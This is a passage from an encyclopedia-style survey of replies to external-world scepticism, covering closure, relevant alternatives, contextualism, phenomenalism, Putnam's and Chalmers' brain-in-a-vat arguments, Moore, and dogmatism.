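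The closure argument claims less about Ruth's evidence. Suppose her experience favours the cup slightly, but not by enough for knowledge. The premise that the rivals have equal support is then false, but she may still not know that she is not in a vat. Dodd (2012), in *Evidentialism and skeptical arguments*, prefers the closure argument for a similar reason, calling its key premise the weaker one. Pritchard, in *The Sources of Scepticism*, treats the two arguments as logically distinct problems, so a solution to one need not solve the other. Anthony Brueckner argued that both depend on a demand for infallible evidence. Briesen (2010), in *Reconsidering Closure, Underdetermination, and Infallibilism*, observes that if Brueckner were right, anyone who thinks we can know things without such evidence could stop worrying about both arguments.

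Both arguments also need a hypothesis that is incompatible with Ruth's belief. The demon that dangles real hands in front of its victim does not meet this requirement, and neither do some dreams. Beebe (2017), in *Does Skepticism Presuppose Explanationism?*, recalls G. E. Moore's story of a Duke of Devonshire who dreamt that he was speaking in the House of Lords and woke up to find that he was. Beebe concludes that what makes a hypothesis sceptical is that it can explain someone's evidence in a way that leaves the person without knowledge. If the sceptic adopts this criterion instead, the vat and the cup become rival explanations, and the sceptic can hardly object when someone asks which is better.

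### Denying closure

The American philosopher Fred Dretske thought that we sometimes know a thing without knowing its obvious consequences. In his 1970 example, you take your son to the zoo and see striped animals in a pen marked "Zebras". Most people would say that you know they are zebras. If they are zebras, they are not mules that the zoo has cleverly disguised. But disguised mules would look just the same, so what you see is no evidence against that possibility. Dretske concluded that you know the animals are zebras but don't know that they are not disguised mules. In the same way, Ruth could know that she has a hand without knowing that she is not a handless brain in a vat.

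Vogel, in *Are There Counterexamples to the Closure Principle?*, answers that you do know that the animals are not disguised mules, because you know that zoos normally show genuine animals and that painting a mule would be a lot of trouble for no obvious purpose. You also need this background knowledge to know that the animals are zebras. If you saw a striped, horse-like animal in a field on a ranch in the American West, it is far from clear that you would know it was a zebra and not an oddly coloured mule.

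Vogel also discusses a harder case. You remember exactly where you parked your car in a big city, and you would ordinarily say that you know where it is. But thieves take hundreds of cars every day, and many people feel that they don't know theirs is not among them, just as they don't know that their lottery ticket will lose, however small its chance of winning. This looks like a failure of closure, but Vogel asks whether you really know where your car is if you don't know that it is still there. An important difference from Ruth's case is that you have statistics showing that some cars are stolen, but there are no statistics on how many people are brains in vats.

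Vogel's defence of closure works in the zoo case because nobody there is questioning your general knowledge of the world. Ruth, however, cannot cite the rarity of vats without assuming much of what the sceptic disputes. So Vogel preserves closure, but the sceptic can still use it.

Robert Nozick gave a separate reason for denying closure in 1981. In his account, to know something you must have a true belief that tracks the truth. You would believe it if it were true, and you would not believe it, by the method you actually used, if it were false. A belief that meets the second condition is called sensitive. Ruth's belief that there is a cup on the table is sensitive, because if Daniel had taken the cup away she would see a bare patch of table. Her belief that she is not a brain in a vat is not sensitive, because she would still believe it if she were one. So on Nozick's account she can know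 that there is a cup on the table without knowing that she is not a brain in a vat.

However, it seems too much to require all knowledge to be sensitive. Suppose you leave a glass of ice-cold lemonade in the hot sun and go indoors for half an hour. You can surely know that it is no longer ice-cold, but if it had somehow stayed cold, you would still believe that it had warmed up. Denying closure also has implausible consequences. Ruth would have to say that she knows she has a hand, that having one means not being a handless brain in a vat, and that for all she knows she is such a brain. Most of us would take the last claim as a reason to withdraw the first. Closure is also meant to explain why careful deduction adds to what we know, which is a lot to give up to block one argument.

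Nozick's account of knowledge doesn't help the sceptic much either. A sceptic who says that Ruth does not know she is not in a vat because her belief is not sensitive has adopted a condition on knowledge that makes closure fail. The sceptic then cannot use closure to conclude that Ruth does not know she has a hand.

Ernest Sosa suggested that people confuse sensitivity with safety. A belief is safe if you would not easily have been wrong in believing it on the same basis. Your belief that the lemonade is warm is safe, because the drink would be warm in nearly any situation like yours. But it is not sensitive, because in the freak case where the drink was not warm, you would still believe it was. Sosa holds that knowledge requires safety, not sensitivity, and that Ruth's belief that she is not in a vat is safe. On his view, she can therefore know it, and closure survives.

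Safety also has an apparent counterexample. Andy is giving a Halloween party at a house that is hard to find, and he has posted Judy at a crossroads to tell guests to take the left road. He does not want Michael there, so if Judy sees Michael, she is to give him the same directions and then phone Andy, who will move the party to a house down the right road. You seriously consider coming disguised as Michael but decide against it at the last moment, and Judy directs you to the left. You seem to know where the party is, though you could very easily have believed the same thing for the same reason and been wrong. A larger difficulty for Sosa's reply is that Ruth's belief is safe only if being in a vat is a remote possibility. If it is, she may know that she is not in one, but the sceptic wanted to know what entitles her to think the possibility is remote.

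Ángel Pinillos's 2023 book *Why We Doubt* tries to explain why people find it so obvious that they do not know they are not in a vat. As Gonnerman and Waterman set out his argument in *Navigating Skepticism*, Pinillos thinks the mind uses a rule of thumb close to Nozick's, that you do not know something if your main evidence for it would be the same even if it were false. This rule approximates a better one, which also takes into account how confident you reasonably were beforehand. Ruth was already very confident yesterday that she had hands, so she must have been at least as confident that she was not a handless brain, and the better rule does not imply that she lacks knowledge. On this account, her sceptical feeling comes from the rule of thumb, and the better rule does not support it.

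Gonnerman and Waterman doubt that this helps the people who need it. They suspect that when most of us consider whether we are brains in vats, we appeal to how things seem rather than to the fact that we have hands, and that those who do appeal to their hands were the least likely to feel the doubt. They also want much more evidence about the psychology. A sceptic would add that it was never settled whether Ruth's confidence yesterday was reasonable.

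### Scepticism without a veil

Many philosophers have hoped to avoid all this by denying that a "veil of perception", a layer of inner items such as sensations, lies between Ruth and the cup. Vogel goes further and supposes, for the sake of argument, that perception directly produces beliefs about the world and that there is no sensory experience. The opening premise of the Deceiver Argument then fails, because Ruth has no experience for her beliefs to rest on.

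Suppose Homer and Rex are identical twins, alike down to the last molecule, and you see Homer. Rex would have had exactly the same effect on your eyes and brain, so you cannot know by perception alone that you are seeing Homer. Vogel first used this example in *Skepticism and Foundationalism*, against Michael Williams. Williams had argued that sceptics presuppose a theory on which beliefs about experience are more basic than beliefs about the world, but the example does not mention experience. The sceptic generalises from it that if two incompatible situations would affect your senses in the same way, you cannot know by perception that you are in one and not the other. A suitable computer could affect Ruth's brain exactly as a cup does, so she cannot know by perception that there is a cup. Unless she has some other source of knowledge, she does not know it.

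Vogel's story of Charlie shows why removing the veil does not help. Charlie is watching a live opera on television when he unplugs the cable from the set and plugs it into a port in his head connected to the visual part of his brain. He now seems to see the opera itself, without a screen or an inference from one. But he cannot distinguish any more situations than before, because anything that would have misled him on television would also mislead him through the cable. Instruments have the same limit. A loose fuel cap and a bad spark plug can both turn on a car's warning light, so the driver cannot tell from the light alone which is the cause.

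The obvious objection is that the principle drawn from the twins is too demanding, since it counts every possible situation. Vogel therefore offers a second argument, the Bottleneck Argument, which requires less of the senses. Ruth does not know by perception that she is not a deceived brain in a vat. She cannot deduce it from what she does know by perception, and she has no other way of knowing it. So she does not know it, and by the closure principle she knows nothing about the external world.

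The claim about perception rests on the fact that perceiving is a causal process. If Ruth knows by perception that a rabbit is in the garden, the rabbit has affected her senses, and without it they would normally have been in a different state. But if she were in a vat, her senses would be in the same state as they are now, so the absence of a vat makes no difference to them. This is a sensitivity condition, but Vogel applies it only to perception, so the lemonade example is no objection to it. Nor does the condition by itself rule out Ruth's perception of the cup, because if there were no cup she would most likely be looking at a bare table, not floating in a vat.

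Moore thought that one could deduce the existence of an external world from the existence of one's hands. Vogel uses the example of a burglar alarm to argue that deduction cannot supply what a detector could not. Yet he is not a sceptic. He rejects the premise that Ruth has no other source of knowledge, because he thinks that the character of her experience as a whole gives her reason to believe that she is not a victim of massive deception.

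### Ignoring remote possibilities

Someone who thinks that the twins prove too much can say that Ruth has to rule out only some alternatives to her belief. Goldman (1976), in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, imagines Henry, who looks at a barn from the road. We would normally say he knows it is a barn. But suppose that, unknown to him, the district is full of papier-mâché barn fronts that look just like barns from where he is. Even if the building he sees is real, we hesitate to say that he knows. On the relevant alternatives view, Henry must rule out the possibility of a fake barn in that district but may ignore it elsewhere, and we may nearly always ignore the possibility of the vat.

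Dretske combined this view with the denial of closure, but Gail Stine showed that one can hold the view and keep closure. She held that you know an irrelevant possibility is false because it is irrelevant, and you need no evidence against it. On her account, Ruth knows both that she has a hand and that she is not in a vat.

Vogel (1999), in *The New Relevant Alternatives Theory*, objects that the ordinary examples do not support knowledge of this kind. Henry has plenty of evidence against fake barns wherever he is, because he knows that people rarely build them. In the strange district he has the same evidence and is merely unlucky. Vogel also finds no principled way of deciding which alternatives are relevant. And if we may reject the vat hypothesis just because it is sceptical, it is hard to see why it ever worries us, when we reject a plain contradiction without hesitation. Vogel had already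 made this point in 1993 against philosophers who dismiss sceptical hypotheses out of hand.

Contextualists explain the worry by comparing "know" with "tall". A ten-year-old can be tall for her class and not tall for a basketball player, so a teacher who calls her tall and a coach who says she isn't don't disagree. Contextualists such as Keith DeRose hold that the standard a person must meet to count as "knowing" also varies with the conversation. When Daniel asks whether Ruth knows where the cup is, the standard is low and she meets it, but when a sceptic brings up the vat, the standard rises until she doesn't. Closure holds within either conversation. Neta (2003), in *Contextualism and the Problem of the External World*, explains that such views are attractive because they try to solve the sceptical puzzle, a set of plausible claims that we cannot all accept together, without calling any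 of the claims false.

The drawback is that the sceptic is right in the conversation where the question comes up. Ruth can't truly tell the sceptic "I know that there is a cup here", even though she could truly have said so to Daniel a minute earlier. Contextualism is also less effective against the underdetermination argument. Lowering the standard helps if Ruth's evidence supports the cup somewhat better than the vat. If it supports both equally, it is hard to see how even a low standard could let her count as knowing one of them. Contextualists who concede that she has no evidence against the vat need some other reason for her to prefer the cup.

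Moretti distinguishes ambitious from modest replies to scepticism. An ambitious reply uses only premises that the sceptic accepts, and he thinks it is unlikely to succeed. A modest reply uses our own standards and tries to show which of the sceptic's premises we can reject while keeping as many as possible of the things we find plausible. Ruth may reasonably settle for a modest reply, but she still has to name the premise she rejects. Calling the vat far-fetched, or saying that she sees cups and not sensations, isn't enough. If she thinks her experience favours the cup, she is denying that it supports the vat equally well, and she has to say where the extra support comes from. If she thinks she needs no evidence against the vat, she has to explain either how she can know without it that she is not in a vat, or how she can know about her hand without knowing that she is not in a vat.

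## Replies from the meaning of words and the nature of objects

Sceptics usually assume that Ruth could be a brain in a vat for her whole life, and that if she were, there would be no cup on her table. Whether they are right depends partly on what the words "vat" and "cup" mean and on what sort of thing a cup is. Berkeley thought that cups consist of experiences, so a demon who gave Ruth all the right experiences would also have given her a cup. Hilary Putnam argued that a lifelong brain in a vat could not think that it was one. Chalmers, in *Structuralism as a Response to Skepticism*, allows that Ruth may be in a vat or a simulation, but argues that her cup would still be real.

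### Objects as patterns of experience

For Berkeley, a table exists only if some mind perceives it. God causes our sensory experience, keeps it orderly, and perceives the table when nobody else is in the room. Chalmers calls this "at least a cousin of the evil-demon hypothesis", except that Berkeley thinks our beliefs about tables are true.

Later philosophers tried to do without God. In 1865 John Stuart Mill described material things as "permanent possibilities of sensation". On this view, the existence of a table in an empty house consists in the fact that anyone who went in would have certain experiences. In the 1930s Ayer made this a claim about language, arguing that we can translate any sentence about a table into sentences about experiences that people have or would have. Peter Carruthers explains the attraction of this view, called phenomenalism, in *The Problem of the External World*.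 Phenomenalists accept the sceptic's claim that nobody can know of anything independent of experience, but try to save common sense by arguing that ordinary talk about tables was only ever about patterns within experience.

Suppose Ruth is in the garden, the house is empty, and she says, "There is a table in the kitchen." Nobody is experiencing the table, so the translation has to mention possible experiences. A first attempt might be:

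*If Ruth were in the kitchen and looked towards the window, she would seem to see a table.*

The second half is about experience, but the first half mentions a kitchen, a window and Ruth's body. The sentence also takes for granted that the light is on, that her eyes work and that nobody has put a screen in front of the table. These are physical conditions, so the phenomenalist has to replace them with experiences too:

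*If Ruth had the experience of walking into the kitchen and looking towards the window, she would have the experience of seeing a table.*

This can be false when the table is there, because she might dream the walk and then dream an empty kitchen. It can also be true when the table is not there, because Daniel might have put up a life-sized photograph. Adding that she would feel a solid edge if she seemed to reach out rules out the photograph, but not the dream. Adding that Ruth is awake, that her senses are working and that the room she enters is her own kitchen introduces more physical conditions, each of which needs its own translation, and those translations face the same difficulty.

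The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm raised an objection of this kind in 1948. He argued that a sentence about a table implies nothing about anyone's experience until we add further facts about the observer and the surroundings. A phenomenalist could answer that the translation is infinitely long, or that the ordinary sentence corresponds only loosely to a large family of conditionals. Either answer may be right, but neither provides the translation. Carruthers knows of no remotely plausible phenomenalist analysis of any proposition about physical objects.

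He also thinks we now have much less reason to attempt one. Traditional empiricists believed that we are born without concepts and must build them all from raw experience. If our visual system is innately structured to present objects in three-dimensional space, as Carruthers argues, we do not need to build the concept of a table from colours and shapes. This doesn't answer the sceptic, because an innate way of representing the world could still misrepresent it.

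Phenomenalists also have difficulty explaining what makes the conditionals true while the house is empty. Most of us would say that Ruth would see a table because there is one there. A phenomenalist cannot give that explanation, because on that view the table consists of the conditionals. The conditionals have to be basic facts, with nothing in the kitchen to account for them.

In 1949 O. K. Bouwsma reached a similar conclusion about the demon with a shorter argument. If a demon makes flowers out of paper, his victims can find out by touching or smelling them. Bouwsma thinks that if the demon improves the deception until nobody could detect it by sight, touch or smell, it no longer counts as what we call an illusion. Chalmers objects that we understand perfectly well the idea of an illusion that nobody can discover. In *Structuralism and the Limits of Skepticism*, he classes phenomenalism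 and idealism as replies on which it is "easy for things to exist".

If phenomenalism were true, a lifelong demon or vat would be no threat, because the pattern of experience would be the same. But a single night's dream, or the rabbit that Duke may have hallucinated after taking LSD, would be as troublesome as before. Ruth would also need a reason to expect experiences she has not yet had, since "there is a table" would now be a claim about many of them. Nor does phenomenalism help her with Daniel's mind. Translations that mention what Daniel would experience presuppose that he has experiences. If they mention only Ruth's experiences, translating his pain in the same way would make it a pattern in her experience, which is not what she meant by it.

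### Thinking about vats from inside one

Putnam's argument, from his 1981 book *Reason, Truth and History*, concerns what a person can refer to and relies on semantic externalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Content Externalism and Skepticism* defines this roughly as the thesis that what our words refer to depends partly on our physical or social environment. Content externalism extends this to what we think. Putnam's best-known example is Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its lakes, though it looks and tastes like water, has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. Oscar lives on Earth, and his counterpart Toscar, whose brain and body work in the same way, lives on Twin Earth. When Oscar points to a glass and says "That is water", he is talking about H₂O. When Toscar says it, he is talking about XYZ. Putnam thought this was already true in 1750, when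 no chemist on either planet could have told the two liquids apart.

Thorpe and Wright, in *Putnam's Proof Revisited*, apply the idea to a scenario in which you have always been a brain in a vat, and nothing else has ever existed except the vat and the computer. For Ruth the argument runs:

1. If Ruth were in this scenario, she could not refer to brains in vats.
2. Ruth can refer to brains in vats.
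3. So Ruth is not in this scenario.

The opening premise assumes that nobody can refer to things of certain kinds without the right sort of causal contact with them. The contact may be indirect, through earlier speakers of the language or through other words used to define the term. A brain that has spent its whole life in a vat has no earlier speakers to rely on, and the vat plays no suitable part in its use of the word "vat". Its word may refer to whatever in the computer's program produces vat-like experiences, or to nothing. Putnam needs only the claim that some contact is necessary, not a full theory of how words refer.

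The second premise seems to assume what Ruth wants to prove, because she can refer to vats only if she is not in the scenario. Briesen (2008), in *Skepticism, Externalism and Inference to the Best Explanation*, adopts a repair from Olaf Müller. If there are no brains, Ruth is not a brain in a vat. If there are brains, her word "brain" refers to them, whereas a lifelong envatted brain's word "brain" would not, so again she is not one. She can reason this way without making any observations.

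Thorpe and Wright also think that the sceptic is in trouble. If Ruth understands the scenario, she can refer to brains in vats and so is not in it, and if she does not understand it, she has nothing to worry about. But they distinguish winning this exchange from having a proof, which should give an open-minded person a reason to accept its conclusion. They imagine a zoologist with malaria who seems to see a jaguar on a sandbar and thinks, "That cat really is a magnificent specimen." According to one theory, nobody can have a thought about *that cat* unless there is a cat there. The zoologist cannot use the theory to reassure himself that he is not hallucinating, because if he doubts his eyes, he should also doubt that he has had such a thought. Thorpe and Wright think that Ruth is better off, provided that life in a vat would change which thoughts she had rather than leave her with none.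 Even so, they conclude only that the charge of begging the question is unproven, not that it is false.

Many people also worry that a lifelong brain in a vat could go through the same sentences and conclude, "I am not a brain in a vat." According to Briesen, the brain would be speaking a different language, "Bit-English", and its conclusion would be true, because it would mean that the brain was not a certain item in the simulation. Ruth can know that her sentence is true, but it seems that it would have been true in either world, so it is unclear how knowing this tells her which world she is in.

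Thorpe and Wright call this worry a muddle. Ruth's conclusion is in English, so it means that she is not a brain in a vat. To fear that she has proved only something about a simulation, she has to think about real brains and the computers that deceive them, which a lifelong victim could not do. Ludwig (1992), in *Brains in a Vat, Subjectivity, and the Causal Theory of Reference*, reports a widespread response that if Putnam's argument worked, we would not know what our own words mean. Ludwig argues that this does not follow. If it did follow, externalists would have to give up the ordinary assumption that we can know what we are thinking without first investigating our surroundings.

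The reply works against anyone who states the worry as a fear of being in a vat, but a related worry remains. The lifelong brain is ignorant of basic facts about itself that it could never put into words, and there might be equally basic facts about us for which we have no words. Thorpe and Wright call this possibility "Cosmic Ignorance". It would not make Ruth's belief in the cup false, so it is not the sceptic's conclusion. Putnam doubted that anyone could describe such a predicament without using concepts that its victims would lack, but Thorpe and Wright suggest that ideas as general as thought, reference and importance may be enough to describe it.

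### Recent vats and other escapes

A sceptic can avoid Putnam's argument by supposing that scientists put Ruth's brain in the vat last night. She learned the word "vat" from vats, so she can have the true thought that she is in one. But this hypothesis threatens fewer of her beliefs than a lifetime in a vat would. In Briesen's example, even if your brain was recently put in a vat, it may be true that a keeper at the Berlin zoo petted the tiger last week.

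Thorpe and Wright think Ruth can use the beliefs that survive to reject the hypothesis, because she knows that as recently as last week nobody was close to being able to keep a brain alive in a vat. Briesen replies that a computer able to produce all her present experiences could probably overwrite her memories too, so her memory of last week's science may be part of the simulation. Thorpe and Wright offer the sceptic a version that needs no such false memories. In this version, scientists put Ruth's brain in a vat a few years ago, after a normal upbringing, and she has acquired all her beliefs about the limits of their technology since then. They leave open whether she can answer it. Briesen turns instead to inference to the best explanation.

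A more abstract hypothesis is that Ruth's experiences fit her beliefs about the world perfectly, but the beliefs are all false. Stating it requires no word like "vat", so the externalist reply may not apply to it. Thorpe and Wright object that the hypothesis explains nothing. They give the example of a detective who has strong evidence that Jon is the murderer. One subordinate says that perhaps Jon didn't do it. Another points out that Jon has an identical twin with access to the knife and a motive for framing him. Only the second gives the detective a reason to keep the case open.

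The demon is harder to dismiss, because it does offer an explanation. Chalmers points out that Putnam's Twin Earth examples work for words like "water" and "tree" but not, it seems, for "person", "believe" or "cause". If so, the demon's victim could think "another mind causes all my experiences" and mean what we mean by it, so Putnam's argument would not rule out the demon.

Externalism also lets Ruth answer a sceptic who argues that a lion and a suitable computer would produce the same belief in her. A lifelong brain in a vat would have had no contact with lions, so its beliefs would not be about them. But this reply does not work against Vogel's argument from the identical twins, because that argument compares effects on the sense organs, not beliefs.

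### Tables made of bits

Putnam briefly considered another possibility, that when the brain in a vat thinks "There is a tree in front of me", it is right, because its word "tree" refers to something in the computer. Chalmers accepts the conclusion but thinks that a causal connection is too little to support it. The word "phlogiston", which early chemists used for a substance they thought burning things gave off, had causes too, and it refers to nothing. His own argument depends on structuralism about the physical world, the view that claims about physical things are equivalent to claims about structure. It goes roughly as follows:

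1. Every claim about physical things is equivalent to a claim about structure.
2. If such a structural claim is true in an ordinary world, it is also true in a simulation that models that world completely.
3. So if it is true in the ordinary world that there is a table, it is true in the simulation too.

Chalmers limits the argument to positive claims, such as "there is a table," because a simulation may involve extra things, including the computer that runs it.

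To see what the structuralist premise means, take his example "There is an object with mass two kilograms three meters from me." A structuralist understands mass as whatever property makes things hard to accelerate, is subject to gravity and normally causes experiences of heaviness. Let *R*₁ stand for a full description of that role, and *R*₂ for a similar description of the role of distance. The sentence then becomes:

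There are an object *x* and quantities *φ* and *ψ* such that *R*₁(*φ*), *R*₂(*ψ*), *φ*(*x*) = 2 and *ψ*(*x*, me) = 3.

The descriptions no longer contain the words "mass" and "distance", but they must mention more than mathematical relations because, as the mathematician Max Newman noted in the 1920s, any world with the right number of things would satisfy a purely mathematical description. Chalmers therefore lets them mention causes, laws of nature, experiences and natural properties, as opposed to arbitrary collections of properties.

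The other premise relies on how simulations work. A complete simulation contains a data structure for each table in the ordinary world, and changes in that data structure affect other data structures and Ruth's experience just as changes in the table would affect other objects and her experience. The data structure therefore plays the role of a table. If Ruth has lived in the simulation all her life, it is what she has always called a table. If she discovered this, she would learn what her table is made of, not that it does not exist.

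Chalmers can therefore keep the closure principle and still reject the sceptic's claim that Ruth can know she has a hand only if she can know she is not in a vat. Having a hand is compatible with being in a vat if the vat hypothesis is only that a computer supplies the brain's signals. A sceptic who adds that the brain has no hands assumes the point in dispute. The underdetermination argument loses its force in the same way, since the existence of the cup is also compatible with being in a vat.

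An obvious objection is that simulated things aren't real. In Chalmers' example, the Empire State Building has a mass of 331 million kilograms, while the circuits running a perfect simulation of it might weigh a few grams. He agrees that the simulated building would not weigh 331 million kilograms, but he thinks "mass" refers to whatever plays the mass role in the speaker's own surroundings. If we are not in a simulation, simulated buildings lack this property. If we have always been in one, mass has been a computational property all along, and our Empire State Building has 331 million kilograms of it. Ruth's case depends on what would be true if her own world were a simulation, not on whether a simulation she built would contain cups.

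Helton (2023), in *On being a lonely brain-in-a-vat*, discusses the complaint that externalists like Putnam change the subject. When someone asks whether she has a cup, externalists assure her that she has something a brain in a vat would call "a cup". Helton thinks a structuralist can avoid the complaint by holding that our own word "cup" applies to anything that plays the right role, whatever it is made of. But Chalmers' full view is partly externalist, and Helton notes that Chalmers does not claim to escape the complaint.

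### Space, strangers and missing models

A simulated world would differ from the world we think we live in. Its laws might have exceptions, and its designer could switch it off. Chalmers replies that we could discover the same about an ordinary world, for instance that a god sustains the laws of nature, without concluding that nothing has mass.

Space is a harder case for him. Ruth's cup seems to be in front of her, with a far side that curves away, and it is hard to see how anything in a computer's memory could be in front of anything else in that sense. If she grasps directly what being in front of something is, and not merely as whatever plays a certain role, the structuralist premise fails. Vogel has also argued that structuralism fails because space differs from its simulated counterparts.

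Chalmers compares space with colour. An apple may look as if a simple quality of redness covers its surface. Science has found only complicated physical properties that cause us to see red, yet we are still right to call apples red. Relativity theory makes size and distance relative to a frame of reference, and some physical theories suggest that space is not basic at all, but people can still be six feet tall. He concludes that spatial properties are those that play a certain role in how things move, how strongly they affect each other and how we experience them. A sceptic will not accept the physics, but Chalmers needs only our judgment that people would still have heights if the physics were true.

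The examples show that our idea of space can survive some large surprises, but not that it could survive every surprise that left the structure intact. Being in a computer's memory may be a surprise it could not survive. Chalmers' fallback is that if ordinary beliefs about space do require more than structure, modern physics gives us reason to think they are false even if there is no vat.

Chalmers's reply is strongest against an isomorphic sceptical hypothesis, in which the hidden causes copy the structure of the ordinary world item by item. One example is a demon who keeps track of every particle. Ruth's table would then consist of the demon's thoughts, much as Berkeley's tables depend on God's. In a simulation of the solar system alone, her beliefs about the table would be true, but many of her beliefs about distant stars would be false. If scientists put her brain in a vat last night,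 some of her beliefs about what is in front of her now are false. If her experiences came about by pure chance, there would be no cup in any sense. Chalmers concedes this and rules it out by inference to the best explanation. He does not try to answer local hypotheses, such as the hypothesis that Duke's rabbit is a hallucination.

Chalmers also does not try to answer scepticism about other minds. Helton imagines a brain in a vat whose makers died out long ago. The people in its simulation respond to everything using what is in effect an enormous look-up table, which pairs each situation with a suitable reply. Following an argument by the philosopher Ned Block, Helton holds that such people have no thoughts or feelings. If Ruth is that brain, the cup and the hand reaching for it are still real on Chalmers's view, but nobody feels pain when the hand touches the cup.

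Helton argues that functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role, does not help extend structuralism to minds. On this view pain, for example, would be the state that injury causes and that in turn causes wincing and the wish for relief. The structuralist identifies a train by features anyone could observe, such as running on tracks and carrying passengers. If "feels joy" worked the same way, it would apply to the look-up-table people, who behave exactly as joyful people do, but it does not apply to them. Plausible kinds of functionalism avoid this result by defining a mental state partly through its relations to other mental states, but nobody can tell from outward behaviour alone whether those relations hold.

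The look-up-table people are only one possibility, but Ruth cannot exclude them by pointing to anything they do. This possibility also threatens much of what she would count as knowledge of the external world. Helton's examples include political affairs, religious practices, artistic movements and historical events. In a world of look-up tables there could be ballot boxes with real slips of paper inside, but nobody would have voted.

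## Justification without inference

Ruth looks at her table and believes that there is a cup on it. Some philosophers think that her perception justifies this belief without any argument from her experience to the cup. The sceptic may be right that such an argument is hard to find, but on this view Ruth doesn't need one.

### Reid's question and Moore's hands

Thomas Reid, a Scottish critic of Hume, held in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764) that perceiving an object comes with an irresistible belief that the object exists, and that this belief does not come from reasoning. In reply to the sceptic who wanted reasoning, Reid asked why he should trust his reason more than his senses. "They came both out of the same shop," he wrote, and if their maker had given him one faulty faculty, the other might be faulty too.

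This is awkward for Descartes, whose demon could deceive him about the sum of two and three as easily as about a fire he seems to see. But Ruth could also treat the two faculties equally by distrusting both. And the sceptic does not have to vouch for reason, as long as Ruth trusts hers and it leads her to conclude that she does not know about the cup. Reid's more modest point is stronger. Any proof that a faculty is reliable has to use some faculty, so anyone who trusts anything must trust something without proof. A sceptic who lets Ruth start from reason and introspection therefore needs to explain why she may not also start from sight.

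In a 1939 lecture, the English philosopher G. E. Moore held up one hand and said, "Here is one hand," then held up the other, adding, "and here is another." He concluded that external objects exist. He thought this a perfectly good proof, because he knew the premises to be true and the conclusion followed from them. He admitted that he could not prove that his hands were there, but thought he could know it without proof. According to Wright (2002), in *(Anti-)Sceptics Simple and Subtle*, Wittgenstein apparently counted the lecture among Moore's finest work, though few modern readers would agree.

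Pryor (2000), in *The Skeptic and the Dogmatist*, finds two ideas in Moore. The first is that we are more certain that there is a hand than we are of any premise a sceptic could use against it, so if we must give something up, it should be a premise. Pryor accepts this but points out that it does not tell us which premise to give up. Someone who hears one of Zeno's arguments that nothing can move may rightly be surer that she has just crossed the room than that every step of the argument is sound, but she still has to find the faulty step to know what went wrong. The second idea, on which Pryor builds his own theory, is that a person can know there is a hand without being able to support this in a way a sceptic would accept.

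### Experience as a reason on its own

According to Pryor's theory, which he calls dogmatism, an experience that represents a cup in front of Ruth gives her justification for believing that there is a cup. This justification is immediate, meaning that it does not rest on her justification for believing anything else. It is also fallible, and further evidence can defeat it. If the words "You are a brain in a vat" scrolled across the bottom of her visual field, she would need some independent reason to dismiss them before she could trust her eyes again.

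Whether a belief has immediate justification does not depend on how quickly it comes. A driver who sees the fuel gauge on "E" may think at once that the tank is empty, but his justification still depends on what he knows about fuel gauges. Similarly, he may say that he sees a policeman ahead, but strictly he sees a figure in a blue coat and relies on knowing how the police dress. Pryor claims immediate justification only for what experience itself represents, and leaves it to psychologists to find out how much that is. Experience may represent a whole hand, or only a flesh-coloured surface of a certain shape. If it represents only surfaces, Ruth has immediate justification for believing that there is something white and curved, but needs further justification for believing that the cup has a far side.

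As Pryor understands the sceptic, Ruth cannot learn anything from perception until she has a reason to reject the demon hypothesis that does not rely on anything she perceives. Similarly, a detective who argues that the butler is guilty because the murderer was left-handed needs grounds for the murderer's left-handedness that do not already assume the butler's guilt. Pryor is willing to grant that Ruth has no such reason to reject the hypothesis, but he denies that she needs one, because her experience justifies her belief in the cup without it.

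She may be unable to convince the sceptic of any of this. Pryor distinguishes having justification for a claim from being able to defend it, and quotes Robert Audi's comparison with a little child, who can have a good character without being able to defend it against attack.

Pryor defends dogmatism largely by appealing to how natural it is. If asked why she believes there is a cup, Ruth would say that she can see it. In *Basic Justification and the Moorean Response to the Skeptic*, Silins points out that this does not settle the matter, because conservatives, as Silins calls dogmatism's opponents, also think that how things look is part of her reason. They add that she must have independent justification for rejecting sceptical hypotheses. Silins thinks it would sound beside the point if Ruth said, "It looks like a cup, and I have good reason to think that no demon is deceiving me." Hardly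 anyone bases a belief about a cup on reasons for rejecting demons, so conservatives may also have to say that our actual beliefs about cups are badly founded, even if good reasons for them exist.

Michael Huemer's *Skepticism and the Veil of Perception* (2001) defends the principle that if something seems true to someone, and they have no evidence that it is false or that the appearance is unreliable, then they have at least some justification for believing it. The principle covers memory and abstract thought as well as perception. Huemer argues that anyone who rejects the principle does so because of how things seem to them, and so relies on it.

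Some appearances, however, are caused by unjustified beliefs. In an example of Susanna Siegel's, Jill believes for no good reason that Jack is angry, and her belief makes his face look angry to her. On Huemer's principle, that appearance gives her some justification for the belief that produced it. Pryor replies to objections of this kind that what causes an experience need not be part of the justification it provides. Sunglasses change how things look, but nobody's beliefs depend on sunglasses for their justification. That seems right about sunglasses, but in Jill's case the cause of the experience is the same belief that the experience is supposed to justify.

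In *Radical Skepticism and Epistemic Intuition* (2021), Michael Bergmann concedes a good deal to the sceptic, including the claim that a demon would explain our experience as well as a real world does, which Lycan disputes in *Explanationist Seeking Agreement with Bergmann* (2025). But Bergmann rejects the principle that Ruth, who feels a cup in her hand, therefore has no justification for believing that she is holding something. Intuitively, her belief is reasonable. The sceptic's general principle also has some intuitive support, but Bergmann trusts the intuition about the particular case more, just as many people would give up a general moral rule that required them to torture a child. The sceptic can object that we find Ruth reasonable only because we already take the external world for granted. But people who find the sceptic's principle plausible have never tried to live by it, and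 their judgment may be no less biased.

### Seeing and seeming to see

Dogmatists like Pryor hold that Ruth would have the same justification if she were hallucinating the cup. Disjunctivists hold that seeing a cup and hallucinating one are different kinds of state, even if the person cannot tell them apart, because the cup is part of what it is to see it. "Ruth seems to see a cup" then means that either she sees a cup or it merely seems to her that she does. John McDowell, who thinks that we can also sometimes see another person's pain, uses this view against the sceptic. He argues that if Ruth sees that there is a cup, her reason for believing in it guarantees that it is there, whereas if she is hallucinating, she has only an appearance to go on. Timothy Williamson's claim that evidence is whatever one knows has a similar result. If Ruth knows there is a cup, she has evidence that no brain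 in a vat has.

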